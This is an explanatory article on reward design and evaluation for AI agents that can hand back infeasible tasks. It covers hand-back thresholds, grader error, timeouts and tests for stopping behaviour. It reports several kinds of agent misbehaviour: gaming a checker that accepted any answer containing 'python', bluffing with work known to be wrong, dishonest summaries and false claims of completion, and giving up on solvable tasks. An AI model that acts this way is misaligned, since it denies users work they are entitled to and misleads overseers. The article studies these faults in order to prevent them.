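1. Start from a bug with a known fix that passes the tests.
2. Remove or change one thing that every fix depends on, such as a file, a permission or a consistent requirement.
3. Make a similar but harmless change to the feasible version, so that traces of editing don't give the answer away.
4. Run the known fix on both versions, and keep the pair only if it passes on the feasible one and fails on the other.

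Editing maths problems to make them infeasible can easily introduce cues that a model could notice without doing any maths. For example, one of the five kinds of edit Shi and colleagues used deletes the question. They let o3-mini choose the kind of edit for each problem, or decline to edit it, to avoid obvious giveaways such as a clock showing 25:15.

Zhong and colleagues ran a check like the one in step 4. They tried both the original fix and an empty one against each altered set of tests, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. The check catches alterations that had no effect, but it can't rule out that some other fix would work.

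With paired tasks, the designer still has to choose how often the agent sees the feasible and infeasible versions. If it sees both equally often and can't yet tell them apart, it earns the most reward under Shi and colleagues' scheme by handing every task back. The designer can prevent this by showing the feasible versions more often, as Liang and colleagues did with their 70% share, or by penalising the agent for handing them back.

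### Solvable tasks with the wrong label

If the designer wrongly labels a task infeasible, the agent learns to stop trying when it could have succeeded. Two members of Shi and colleagues' team checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and judged 86.93% of them correct. The judgement was hard even for them, with an agreement score of 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

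Suppose eight runs attempt to fix a bug that is mislabelled as infeasible. Four find a working fix, two submit a wrong one and two hand the bug back. Because of the label, the two that hand it back get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, including the four with a working fix.

| How the run ended | Advantage with the right label | Advantage with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Working fix | +1.00 | −0.58 |
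| Wrong fix | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Hand-back | −1.00 | +1.73 |

When a solvable task is labeled infeasible, training discourages successful runs as much as failed ones. If 13% of the infeasible labels are wrong, the error affects 1.3% of all training tasks when 10% are labeled infeasible, and 6.5% when half are. These errors may do disproportionate damage, because solvable tasks mistaken for impossible ones are likely to be those where persistence matters.

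Labelling a task infeasible because the agent has never solved it is riskier still. An agent that fixes a bug one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. Such labels also go out of date. A job too large for today's model, like some of those in GPT-5's training, may be feasible for the next version, which would then earn a reward for declining work it could do.

The designer doesn't need to label unaltered tasks as feasible or infeasible if the reward penalizes errors. The penalty makes handing back the better choice whenever the agent's chance of success is below the threshold, whether the bug is impossible to fix or just too hard for the agent, and a successful fix still earns 1. Tasks with deliberately contradictory tests do need the label, because the grader can't count a pass as a success. A person should inspect any run that passes those tests, because either the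 agent cheated or the task was solvable after all.

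## Combining the terms and working out which behaviour pays

A designer can choose an error penalty, a hand-back reward and an effort charge that are each sensible alone, and still get an agent that gives up on work it would probably have finished. These terms all affect the same decision, so the designer has to judge them together.

As before, a correct fix earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and a hand-back earns *h*. Every run also pays for effort, and *C* is the charge the agent expects from now until it finishes. Continuing then earns, on average,

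*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × λ − *C* = *p*(1 + λ) − λ − *C*

Handing back earns *h*, so it pays when

*p* < (*h* + λ + *C*) / (1 + λ)

This threshold rests on some assumptions:

- The agent gets no later chance to hand the task back.
- Every run that continues ends in a submission, and the grader catches every error.
- *C* is the same whether the run succeeds or fails.

The last assumption is the easiest to drop. If a successful run is charged *C*ₛ and a failed one *C*f, the threshold becomes (*h* + λ + *C*f) / (1 + λ + *C*f − *C*ₛ). Setting *C*f to zero gives the earlier formula for a charge on successes only. If failed runs take twice as long as successful ones, and so are charged 0.6 instead of 0.3, the threshold at λ = 1 and *h* = 0 is 0.70, compared with 0.65 when both are charged 0.3.

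### Three bugs under eight rewards

Suppose the coding agent faces a promising bug (*p* = 0.6), a doubtful one (0.2) and a hopeless one (0.01). The table shows how much more it earns on average by continuing than by handing back.

| *h*, λ, *C* | Threshold | Promising | Doubtful | Hopeless | Behaviour that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.01 | Push on with everything |
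| 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.29 | Stop unlikely work, but submit a guess |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −0.98 | Continue only if success is likelier than failure |
| 0, 1, 0.3 | 0.65 | −0.10 | −0.90 | −1.28 | Hand back all three |
| 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.29 | Hand back unlikely work |
| 0.3, 1, 0.3 | 0.80 | −0.40 | −1.20 | −1.58 | Hand back all but near-certain successes |
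| 0, 0, 0.3 on success only | 0 | +0.42 | +0.14 | +0.01 | Push on with everything, but finish quickly |
| 0, 1, 0.3 on success only | 0.59 | +0.02 | −0.66 | −0.98 | Continue, barely, with the promising bug |

An effort charge of 0.3 and a hand-back reward of 0.3 give the same threshold while the work is still to be done, but they reward different behaviour once an agent has an untested patch. Submitting that patch takes no more work, so the remaining effort charge is zero. If only effort carries a charge, the threshold for submitting is therefore 0, and submitting beats handing back however bad the patch is. With the hand-back reward, the threshold stays at 0.30. An agent trained with only an effort charge therefore learns to stop working but doesn't learn to admit that it failed.

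A penalty on successes also causes problems if it removes the whole reward. *ExpThink* (2026) describes training a small reasoning model with several different scores for correct answers that were too long. When those answers scored zero, the same as wrong ones, the model learned to write very short answers and became less accurate. Raising the score to 0.3 restored only part of the lost accuracy.

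### How modest terms add up

Subtracting the threshold from 1 gives the largest chance of failure at which continuing still pays:

(1 − *h* − *C*) / (1 + λ)

The agent can accept up to a 70% chance of failure if the only added term is a hand-back reward of 0.3 or an effort charge of 0.3. With only a penalty of 1, it can accept up to 50%. With all three, the numerator falls to 0.4 and the penalty halves the result, so the limit is 20%. The agent would keep working on the promising bug under any one of these terms, but it quits when all three apply.

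A team could easily end up in this situation by accident. It might add the penalty after complaints about broken patches, the hand-back reward to discourage bluffs, and the effort charge when the computing bill arrives. If *h* and *C* add up to 1 or more, continuing earns no more than handing back even when success is certain, and changing λ can't fix this.

### Experiments that combine terms

Most of the training experiments so far changed one term at a time. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a combination. The researchers trained four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on questions of which about 60% were unanswerable. The basic reward was for the right response, which meant abstaining if the question had no answer. Another version added a penalty of 0.0001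 for each token above a small threshold, whether or not the response was right. The researchers' own version instead penalised the share of the reasoning that came after the model first noted that information was missing.

| Reward | Accuracy on answerable questions | Reasoning tokens, answerable | Reasoning tokens, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1,055 | 1,261 |
| Right or wrong only | −2 points | 1,068 | 1,170 |
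| With a charge per token | −9 points | 275 | 243 |
| With a charge after noticing the gap | −3 points | 689 | 591 |

All three rewards made the models abstain on more of the unanswerable questions. Only the per-token penalty did much damage elsewhere, and it did more than its size would suggest. For the 4-billion-parameter models, it reduced the reward for a 1,055-token run by only about 0.09, but reasoning on answerable questions fell by 74%. A plausible cause is that training used GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty when the runs in a group differ only in length.

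The same division may explain the results in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), which trained separate models with a penalty of 1 and hand-back rewards (*h*) of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0. The formula gives thresholds of 0, 0.05, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 for these values. The model trained at −1 answered nearly everything. The one trained at −0.9 abstained far more, and raising *h* further made little difference. Wei and colleagues, who devised this reward scheme, had seen a more gradual change between −0.5 and 0.5, so the formula predicts behaviour better in some set-ups than in others.

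Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, designed several reward terms together. Their model first outputs a verdict on whether the question can be answered, and receives a reward of 1 for acting on that verdict. On a well-posed question, a correct answer adds 1, a wrong answer adds 0 and abstaining subtracts 1. If information is missing, abstaining adds 1 and answering adds 0. A length term of at most 0.1 applies only to failures.

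The verdict reward is available whichever way the model decides, so it cancels. Leaving out the small length term, suppose the model thinks the question is well-posed with probability *w*, and would then answer correctly with probability *p*. Answering earns *wp* and abstaining earns (1 − *w*) − *w*, so answering pays when

*w* > 1 / (2 + *p*)

As *p* falls from 1 to 0, this threshold only rises from 0.33 to 0.5. The reward therefore teaches the model to judge whether a question has an answer, but gives it almost no incentive to judge whether it can find that answer. It taught the first judgement well. After ordinary GRPO, one of the paper's models noticed the missing information in 77.8% of such questions but abstained on only 63.6%. With the full method, models that noticed a gap almost always abstained.

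### The threshold a user would want

The same calculation works with the user's own values. Suppose a working fix is worth 100 to the user, a wrong one costs 50, a hand-back is worth 10 and the remaining work costs 5. Continuing is better for the user when

100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 5 > 10

or *p* > 65/150, which is about 0.43. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive an equivalent rule from losses: the threshold is 1 minus the cost of handing back divided by the cost of an error, both measured against a correct result. Here a hand-back gives up 90 but saves 5 of work, and an error gives up 150, so the threshold is 1 − 85/150, again 0.43.

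To build a matching reward, the designer can divide every term by the value of success. This gives λ = 0.5, *h* = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.05 for the remaining work. Other combinations also give a threshold of 0.43, but only for this amount of work.

| Reward | Threshold if remaining work costs the user 5 | If it costs 30 | If it costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's values divided by 100 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
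| λ = 0.76, *h* = 0, no charge | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| λ = 0, *h* = 0.43, no charge | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Adjusting one term to compensate for an error in another causes a similar problem. If the effort charge is 0.3 where it should be 0.05, lowering *h* to −0.15 brings the threshold back to 0.43. But once the agent has finished the work and only has to decide whether to submit, the threshold is 0.23 instead of the user's 0.40, so it submits too many doubtful patches. Setting the charge to 0.05 avoids this.

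A hand-back reward that varies from task to task doesn't necessarily move the threshold either. Pan and colleagues object that a penalty of 1 fixes the threshold at 0.5, and derive a hand-back reward of 1 − 2*p*. But attempting is worth 2*p* − 1, so the two are still equal at *p* = 0.5. The variable reward only increases the difference in value between attempting and handing back on either side of that threshold.

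### Keeping the user's prices out of training

Users' values differ, and training an agent to respond to a penalty stated in its prompt only partly works. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on prompts with varying penalties, and changing the penalty shifted its behaviour much less than training a separate model for each penalty did.

Che and colleagues propose removing the hand-back from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, *c*, and the user's threshold is applied to *c* only after training. The reward for the report is 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is highest on average when *c* equals the true chance of being right. A separate reward for correctness has to outweigh the reward for the report. Otherwise, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.79 for honestly reporting 30% confidence,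 but could get 1 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

This method raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%, on the kind of question mix that had made the same small model stop answering. The experiments covered short factual questions. A separate probe read the model's confidence from its internal state, so whether an agent could report that confidence in words remains untested.

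With this approach, a change in prices requires no new training. Shaikh (2026) makes this argument in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* for a small model that can pass its work to a larger one, because the estimate of success stays the same and only the threshold has to be recalculated. The approach depends on a good estimate. In Shaikh's simulation, making 30% of the failing cases look like successes lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model passed fewer cases to the larger one.

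### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose the grader accepts a share *a* of wrong fixes and rejects a share *b* of correct ones. If *T* is the threshold with a perfect grader, submission pays when the chance of acceptance exceeds *T*, which means

*p* > (*T* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

as long as the grader is better than chance. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collect error rates from 58 studies. The table applies some of them to the reward with λ = 1, *C* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.

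| Grader | Accepts wrong | Rejects correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Rule-based maths checker | about 0% | 14% | 0.76 |
| Rule-based checker on science questions | assumed 0% | 42% | None: hand back everything |
| Language model judging maths | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.63 |

When a checker rejects correct answers, agents hand tasks back too early. On the science questions, the checker would reject correct answers so often that even an agent certain of its answer would expect to lose 0.14 by submitting it.

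The language model judge's errors nearly cancel in this example, but not under every reward. With the same effort charge and no error penalty, *T* is 0.30. The judge accepts 33.6% of wrong answers (*a* = 0.336), so the agent earns more reward on average by finishing and submitting than by handing the task back, even if its work is certain to be wrong. Whenever *a* exceeds *T*, there is no hand-back threshold, and bluffing earns more on average.

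These rates also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from stronger ones. If the verifier never rejected correct work, that drop would lower the threshold in the table from 0.49 to zero. Errors that the agent can trigger on purpose matter most. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

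### When runs can time out

An error penalty discourages hopeless work only if hopeless runs end in an error. Suppose a run that continues has a chance *t* of hitting the limit, where it scores 0 apart from the effort charge. The threshold is then

(*h* + λ(1 − *t*) + *C*) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 1, *C* = 0.3 and *h* = 0, a 50% chance of timing out lowers the break-even probability of success from 0.65 to 0.40. The agent continues with worse prospects because the half of its runs that time out avoid the penalty.

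Masking timeouts weakens the scheme further, because a masked run counts as average and avoids the effort penalty. If the other runs in the group have an average reward above 0, the agent therefore does better by continuing on the hopeless bug until it times out than by handing it back.

### When the agent can quit at the first step

*C* covers only the remaining work, so it is largest at the start. With λ = 1 and *h* = 0, an agent that starts with *C* = 0.5 has a threshold of 0.75 at the first step and 0.55 once *C* has fallen to 0.1. The formula therefore favours quitting most strongly at the start, when the agent has learned least about the task.

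Shaikh's simulation shows how badly the combined formula can perform when the agent could also stop later. The small model would answer 60% of questions correctly on its own, and it received evidence about its chances at each of 40 tokens. An equivalent of the combined formula set the first threshold at 0.83, so the model handed over 62% of questions after one token and 68% in all. Of the final answers, 93.4% were right. A schedule that allowed for later hand-overs kept the threshold below 0.1 until the last token, when it rose to 0.75. It handed over 40% of questions and got 96.0% right, at a lower total cost. The gap would probably be smaller for a real agent, because the simulated evidence was unusually clear and each token added little to the total cost.

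A reward doesn't need a special term for this option value, since an agent that learns well will discover that investigating first earns more. But an agent may settle for the quick hand-back before it learns to investigate, a failure Zhang and colleagues call "lazy refusal".

A penalty for handing back delays it, but raising the penalty has less and less effect. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives the best policy for an agent that can search for a missing requirement or ask a person. The agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. For a coding agent, the designer could instead award the full *h* only when the report includes evidence that the grader can check, such as a failed attempt to reproduce the crash. An agent that finds in its first step that a file is missing can still hand back at once, because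 the grader can check that the file is missing.

### Auditing a proposed reward

Designers can find many of these faults before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published rewards for self-driving cars, nine of which they could score. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashed halfway than to leaving the car parked. Knox and colleagues then calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score equally under each reward, which is equivalent to a hand-back threshold. None of the nine thresholds required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of the rewards was written for a racing game. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error.

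A similar audit for an agent that can hand tasks back could go as follows:

1. **List the endings.** Write down every way a run can end, including timeouts, broken tool calls and needless questions, with its full score after charges, discounts and masking. Count each harm once: if the 50 for a wrong fix already includes the time to undo it, a separate charge for that time counts it twice.
2. **Compare the order.** Rank the endings as the user would, and check that the scores agree. A broken patch shouldn't outscore an honest hand-back, and neither should a timeout.
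3. **Compare the thresholds.** Calculate the user's threshold and the reward's at the first step, halfway through and just before submission. Treat the early figures as upper limits if the agent can hand back later.
4. **Add the grader's errors.** Repeat the calculation with measured error rates, then with the worse rates that might hold once the agent has learned what gets accepted.
5. **Try the extreme policies.** Using the starting agent's success rates, compare the average score for attempting every training task with the score for handing them all back. With an average *p* of 0.5, λ = 1 and *C* = 0.3, attempting everything averages −0.3, so an agent that can't yet tell tasks apart gains by quitting. Che and colleagues note that at least 33 of the leading models in a 2025 comparison scored below zero at a penalty of 1. Knox and colleagues suggest starting such a penalty low and raising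 it to its true value as the agent improves.
6. **Run the algorithm by hand.** Calculate the advantages for a group in which every attempt fails and for one in which every attempt succeeds. If a hand-back reward of 0.05 or a difference of ten tokens produces a full-sized push, change the scaling before adjusting the scores.

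## Testing whether the trained agent stops for the right reasons

Auditing a reward on paper shows which behaviour it favours, but the agent may have learned something else. So the designer also has to test the agent, and its success rate can't show why it stops.

Suppose half the bugs in a set take 20 steps to fix and the other half can't be fixed. One coding agent hands a bug back when the evidence shows it can't be fixed. A second hands back any unfinished bug at step 60, and a third keeps working until the limit of 150 steps. All three fix half of the bugs, and their performance differs only when conditions change. If some bugs take 80 steps, the second agent hands back work it could have finished. If the designer raises the limit to 300, the third agent spends twice as many steps on every unfixable bug.

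### A search tool that stops working

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, varied the conditions to tell such habits apart. They gave agents HotpotQA questions, a search tool covering ten paragraphs per question, and a limit of eight actions. They made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. In some runs every result was useless. In others the tool recovered after one, two or three failures, broke at the third result, or worked throughout. This mix meant that an agent couldn't do well by always giving up or always carrying on.

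After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether that result had been useful. They asked on a copy of the conversation, so the exchange couldn't affect the run. The seven agents were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning.

Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgements of a failing tool's results, the agents called them useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions. Otherwise they usually kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and then answered only one of them without being forced to. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

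Mistaken optimism about further searching doesn't fully explain this. The researchers also asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

### Comparing runs at the same step

An agent that stops because of the evidence should stop more often after a longer run of useless results. But when a tool fails from the start, the run grows with every step, so an agent that stops at the sixth action whatever the results would also appear to respond to the evidence.

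Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore compare two groups of runs at the same step. In the first, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In the second, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The time-matched contrast is the share of runs in which the agent answers in the first group, minus the share in the second, averaged over several steps. If the shares are 2% and 8%, for example, the contrast is −0.06. The average excludes the last action because it is the agent's final chance to answer.

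An agent scores above zero if it stops because useless results have accumulated, and about zero if it stops after a fixed number of actions or at the deadline. In simulations, an agent that answered after five useless results scored +0.38, while one that always answered at the sixth action scored 0.

The table gives the contrast for four open models under different instructions. In the last column, the software forced an answer after five useless results in a row.

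| Model | No added instructions | Told the limit | Told the limit and a price per call | Told the stopping rule | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

An agent that has found something useful may sensibly answer, so a negative contrast isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers used a statistical model to separate out this effect. When the smaller models had no added instructions, useless results had almost no effect on when they stopped. Each further useless result changed their probability of answering by −0.02 to −0.01, compared with +0.15 to +0.17 under the enforced rule.

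### Doubling the limit and stating a price

The simplest way to detect an agent that waits for the deadline is to move the deadline. The researchers told the agents how many actions they had left and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. They then raised the limit from 8 actions to 16. These are the results when every search failed:

| Model, told the limit | Typical answering action | Tool calls per question | Correct |
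|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9.0% → 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 5.7% → 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20.3% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33.0% → 34.7% |

The three smaller models made about twice as many calls with no clear gain. Under the enforced rule, the typical answering action stayed the same when the limit doubled.

Success rates under the eight-action limit did not show this difference. Averaged over all tool conditions, Qwen3-32B answered 58.1% correctly when told the limit and 57.2% under the enforced rule. Qwen2.5-7B did much better when told the limit (32.8% versus 23.7%) because its main fault was answering too early.

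Another version of the prompt added a penalty for tool calls. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong or missing one earned 0, and each tool call lost the agent 0.05 points. Under this scoring, another call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. The smaller models still answered mostly at the deadline and did no better than when they were told only the limit. When Qwen3-32B stopped depended partly on the evidence.

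An agent can earn a high score without basing its decision to stop on the evidence. When told the price, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question and was no more likely to stop after a longer failure. It still got 66.3% right, compared with 51.8% unaided and 61.1% under the enforced rule. The runs with a stated price also had fixes for formatting errors, which explains some of that lead.

### What enforcing the rule changed

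Enforcement raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence. Enforcement raised its success with a failing tool from 40% to 51%, but its average gain across all conditions was too small to distinguish from chance.

The rule suits only tools that fail in the expected way. The researchers chose the threshold of five for tools that recovered within three failures. When the tool recovered after exactly five failures, enforcing the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7%, because it ended the search just before the tool would have worked. A fixed rule can make an agent stop too early even when the agent judges every result correctly.

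### What this says about rewards

Search-R1 is the only one of the seven agents whose training the study discusses as a possible influence on stopping. When its search tool always failed, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and kept searching until it ran out of actions on 45%. After judging five results in a row useless, it answered 29 of 165 questions (18%). At the same step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failures than after a shorter one.

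Search-R1's own judgements were unreliable, since it also called 89% of real results useless. The researchers therefore based this last comparison on when they had broken the tool. Search-R1's training rewarded only the outcome and did not penalise searching, so its long searches fit the threshold formula.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues varied prompts and tools, but they trained no models and had no version of Search-R1 with a different reward for comparison. An agent that ignores a penalty described in its prompt might still learn from receiving that penalty thousands of times in training. To test this, a designer could train copies of one agent that differ only in the penalty per call, then measure the time-matched contrast and double the limit for each copy.

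In this experiment, an agent that stopped also had to answer, often from memory, and a wrong answer scored no worse than none. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of 284 answers right, or 40%. With a penalty of 1 for each error, those forced answers would average −0.2, so handing the questions back would be better. The study provides strong evidence of futile searching, but it doesn't test whether agents choose the right way to stop.

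### How well agents predict their own failures

To stop at the right time, an agent needs some sign that it is likely to fail. As part of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) tested 14 models on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

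They scored the replies on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures how often a successful task gets higher confidence than a failed one, where guessing scores 0.5. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but mostly worsened on GAIA.

To apply a hand-back threshold, an agent needs both calibration and discrimination, meaning higher confidence on tasks it will complete than on tasks it will fail. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.65 it would never hand anything back, including tasks it was certain to fail. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate of 15 agents is close to this case, with 80.0% accuracy and a discrimination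 score of 0.54, compared with a highest score of 0.75. In a later update to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall on GAIA than their predecessors.

Agents may also base their confidence on the wrong evidence. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined five agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agents' confidence varied with the number of commands that had returned errors, but that number was unrelated to success. Rewarding such an agent for handing a task back when its confidence is low could teach it to quit whenever it sees a few error messages.

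These scores come from questions asked after the work was over, but an agent has to decide whether to hand back a task while working on it. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes a separate probe that asks for the probability that a task can be completed, with no effect on the run. It then compares the replies on feasible and blocked tasks. A designer who already has matched pairs from training can hold some out for this test.

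### Measuring hand-backs and the successes they forgo

The first test measures how the hand-back rate varies with task difficulty. The designer disables handing back, runs the trained agent several times on each held-out task, and groups the tasks by success rate. The designer then restores the option and measures how often the agent uses it in each group. The rate should be low for tasks the agent usually solves and high for those it almost never solves. If the rate is similar in every group, the agent isn't using what it learns about the task to decide when to stop.

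Disabling the hand-back can show whether an agent that has learned to quit is still able to do the work, as Che and colleagues' model was. The test should also run the agent in the same software it will run in when used in practice. Scale AI tested coding agents on tasks that require judging when to ask a person. Tailored instructions raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code.

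The second test is forced continuation. When the agent hands a task back, the designer restores the state just before the hand-back, removes that option and lets the agent continue. Any successes are ones the hand-back would have prevented. Each state needs several continuations, because an average over all hand-backs can hide mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 100 hand-backs had an 80% chance of success and the other 80 had a 10% chance. The average is 24%, well below a threshold of 0.65, but the 20 hand-backs with an 80% chance were premature.

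Luck can also make a justified hand-back look premature. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task will succeed in at least six of eight continuations about 14% of the time. The designer should therefore run a second batch of continuations for the hand-backs that look premature.

Checking only whether the agent finished the task can't show whether it stopped for the right reasons. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions are met. By that definition, every justified hand-back of an infeasible task would count as an error. The definition works better when the task is known to be feasible. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), qwen3.7-max stopped work on a feasible research project after four turns and about 65 seconds, with a hypothesis but no experiment.

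### Measuring waste in long runs

For long runs, the designer can save the agent's work at regular intervals and test what would have happened if it had stopped there. Suppose 100 runs reach step 100. If the agent submitted its code at that point, 5 fixes would pass. If all the runs continued to step 150, 8 would pass. If each step costs the user a thousandth of the value of a fix, the extra 5,000 steps gain three fixes but cost as much as five are worth.

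In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how many steps agents took after fixing a bug. They saved the code after every step and later ran the official tests on each version. In Claude Haiku 5.5's successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the first correct fix typically appeared at step 9, and the agent continued for another 10 steps. GPT-6 Luna typically continued for 6 steps after its first correct fix.

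Agents spent 48–63% of these extra steps on checks such as running tests. Some checking was sensible because the agents couldn't see the official tests, so the figures are an upper limit on the waste. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent kept working, broke the fix and ended with a wrong one.

A long run alone isn't evidence that an agent is persisting in vain. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer Claude models took noticeably more actions on GAIA's hard tasks, but only comparing these runs with ones stopped earlier could show whether the extra actions helped. The designer should also double the limit and break a tool on purpose, as in the search experiment, to see whether the agent responds to the evidence or to the deadline.

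### Checking final reports

The designer should compare every final report with the tests, files and logs. To tell a bluff from an honest mistake, the designer can check whether the run contains a warning that the report leaves out, such as a failed test. If it doesn't, the designer can make a copy of the conversation and ask the agent about the work there.

Early stopping and false reports can occur together. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long patient-advocacy cases, allowing up to 150 actions per case. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 219 reached the action limit. Agents also often reported that an incomplete case was complete. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, while a model called Inkling used all its actions in 54% of its runs. A higher limit might help Inkling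 but probably wouldn't help Gemini.

Recent system cards give mixed evidence on honesty. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to lie.

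Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 overreached while trying to complete the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure and OpenAI's deception rates for GPT-5 don't show how often a model gives up on work it could have finished.

### Tracking the rates through training

The designer should repeat these tests on the same held-out tasks throughout training, starting early because an agent can quickly learn to hand everything back. The designer should also count each kind of ending separately, including masked runs and clarifying questions, since Cursor noticed a fault in its reward when the share of replies with edits fell.

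| Measure | Premature hand-back | Futile persistence | Bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-back rate by difficulty | High on tasks the agent can solve | Low on infeasible tasks, with many runs reaching the limit | Low on infeasible tasks, with many submissions |
| Forced continuation after a hand-back | Many successes | Few hand-backs to test, and few successes | Few hand-backs to test, and few successes |
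| Forced stopping in long runs | Few long runs to test | Later steps add almost no successes | Submitted work fails, and stopping earlier would have lost nothing |
| Final reports | May be accurate, or may exaggerate an obstacle | Missing, or sent only at the limit | Claim success that the records contradict |
| Change during training | Hand-backs of solvable tasks rise | Runs lengthen while success stays flat | Claimed successes rise faster than verified ones |
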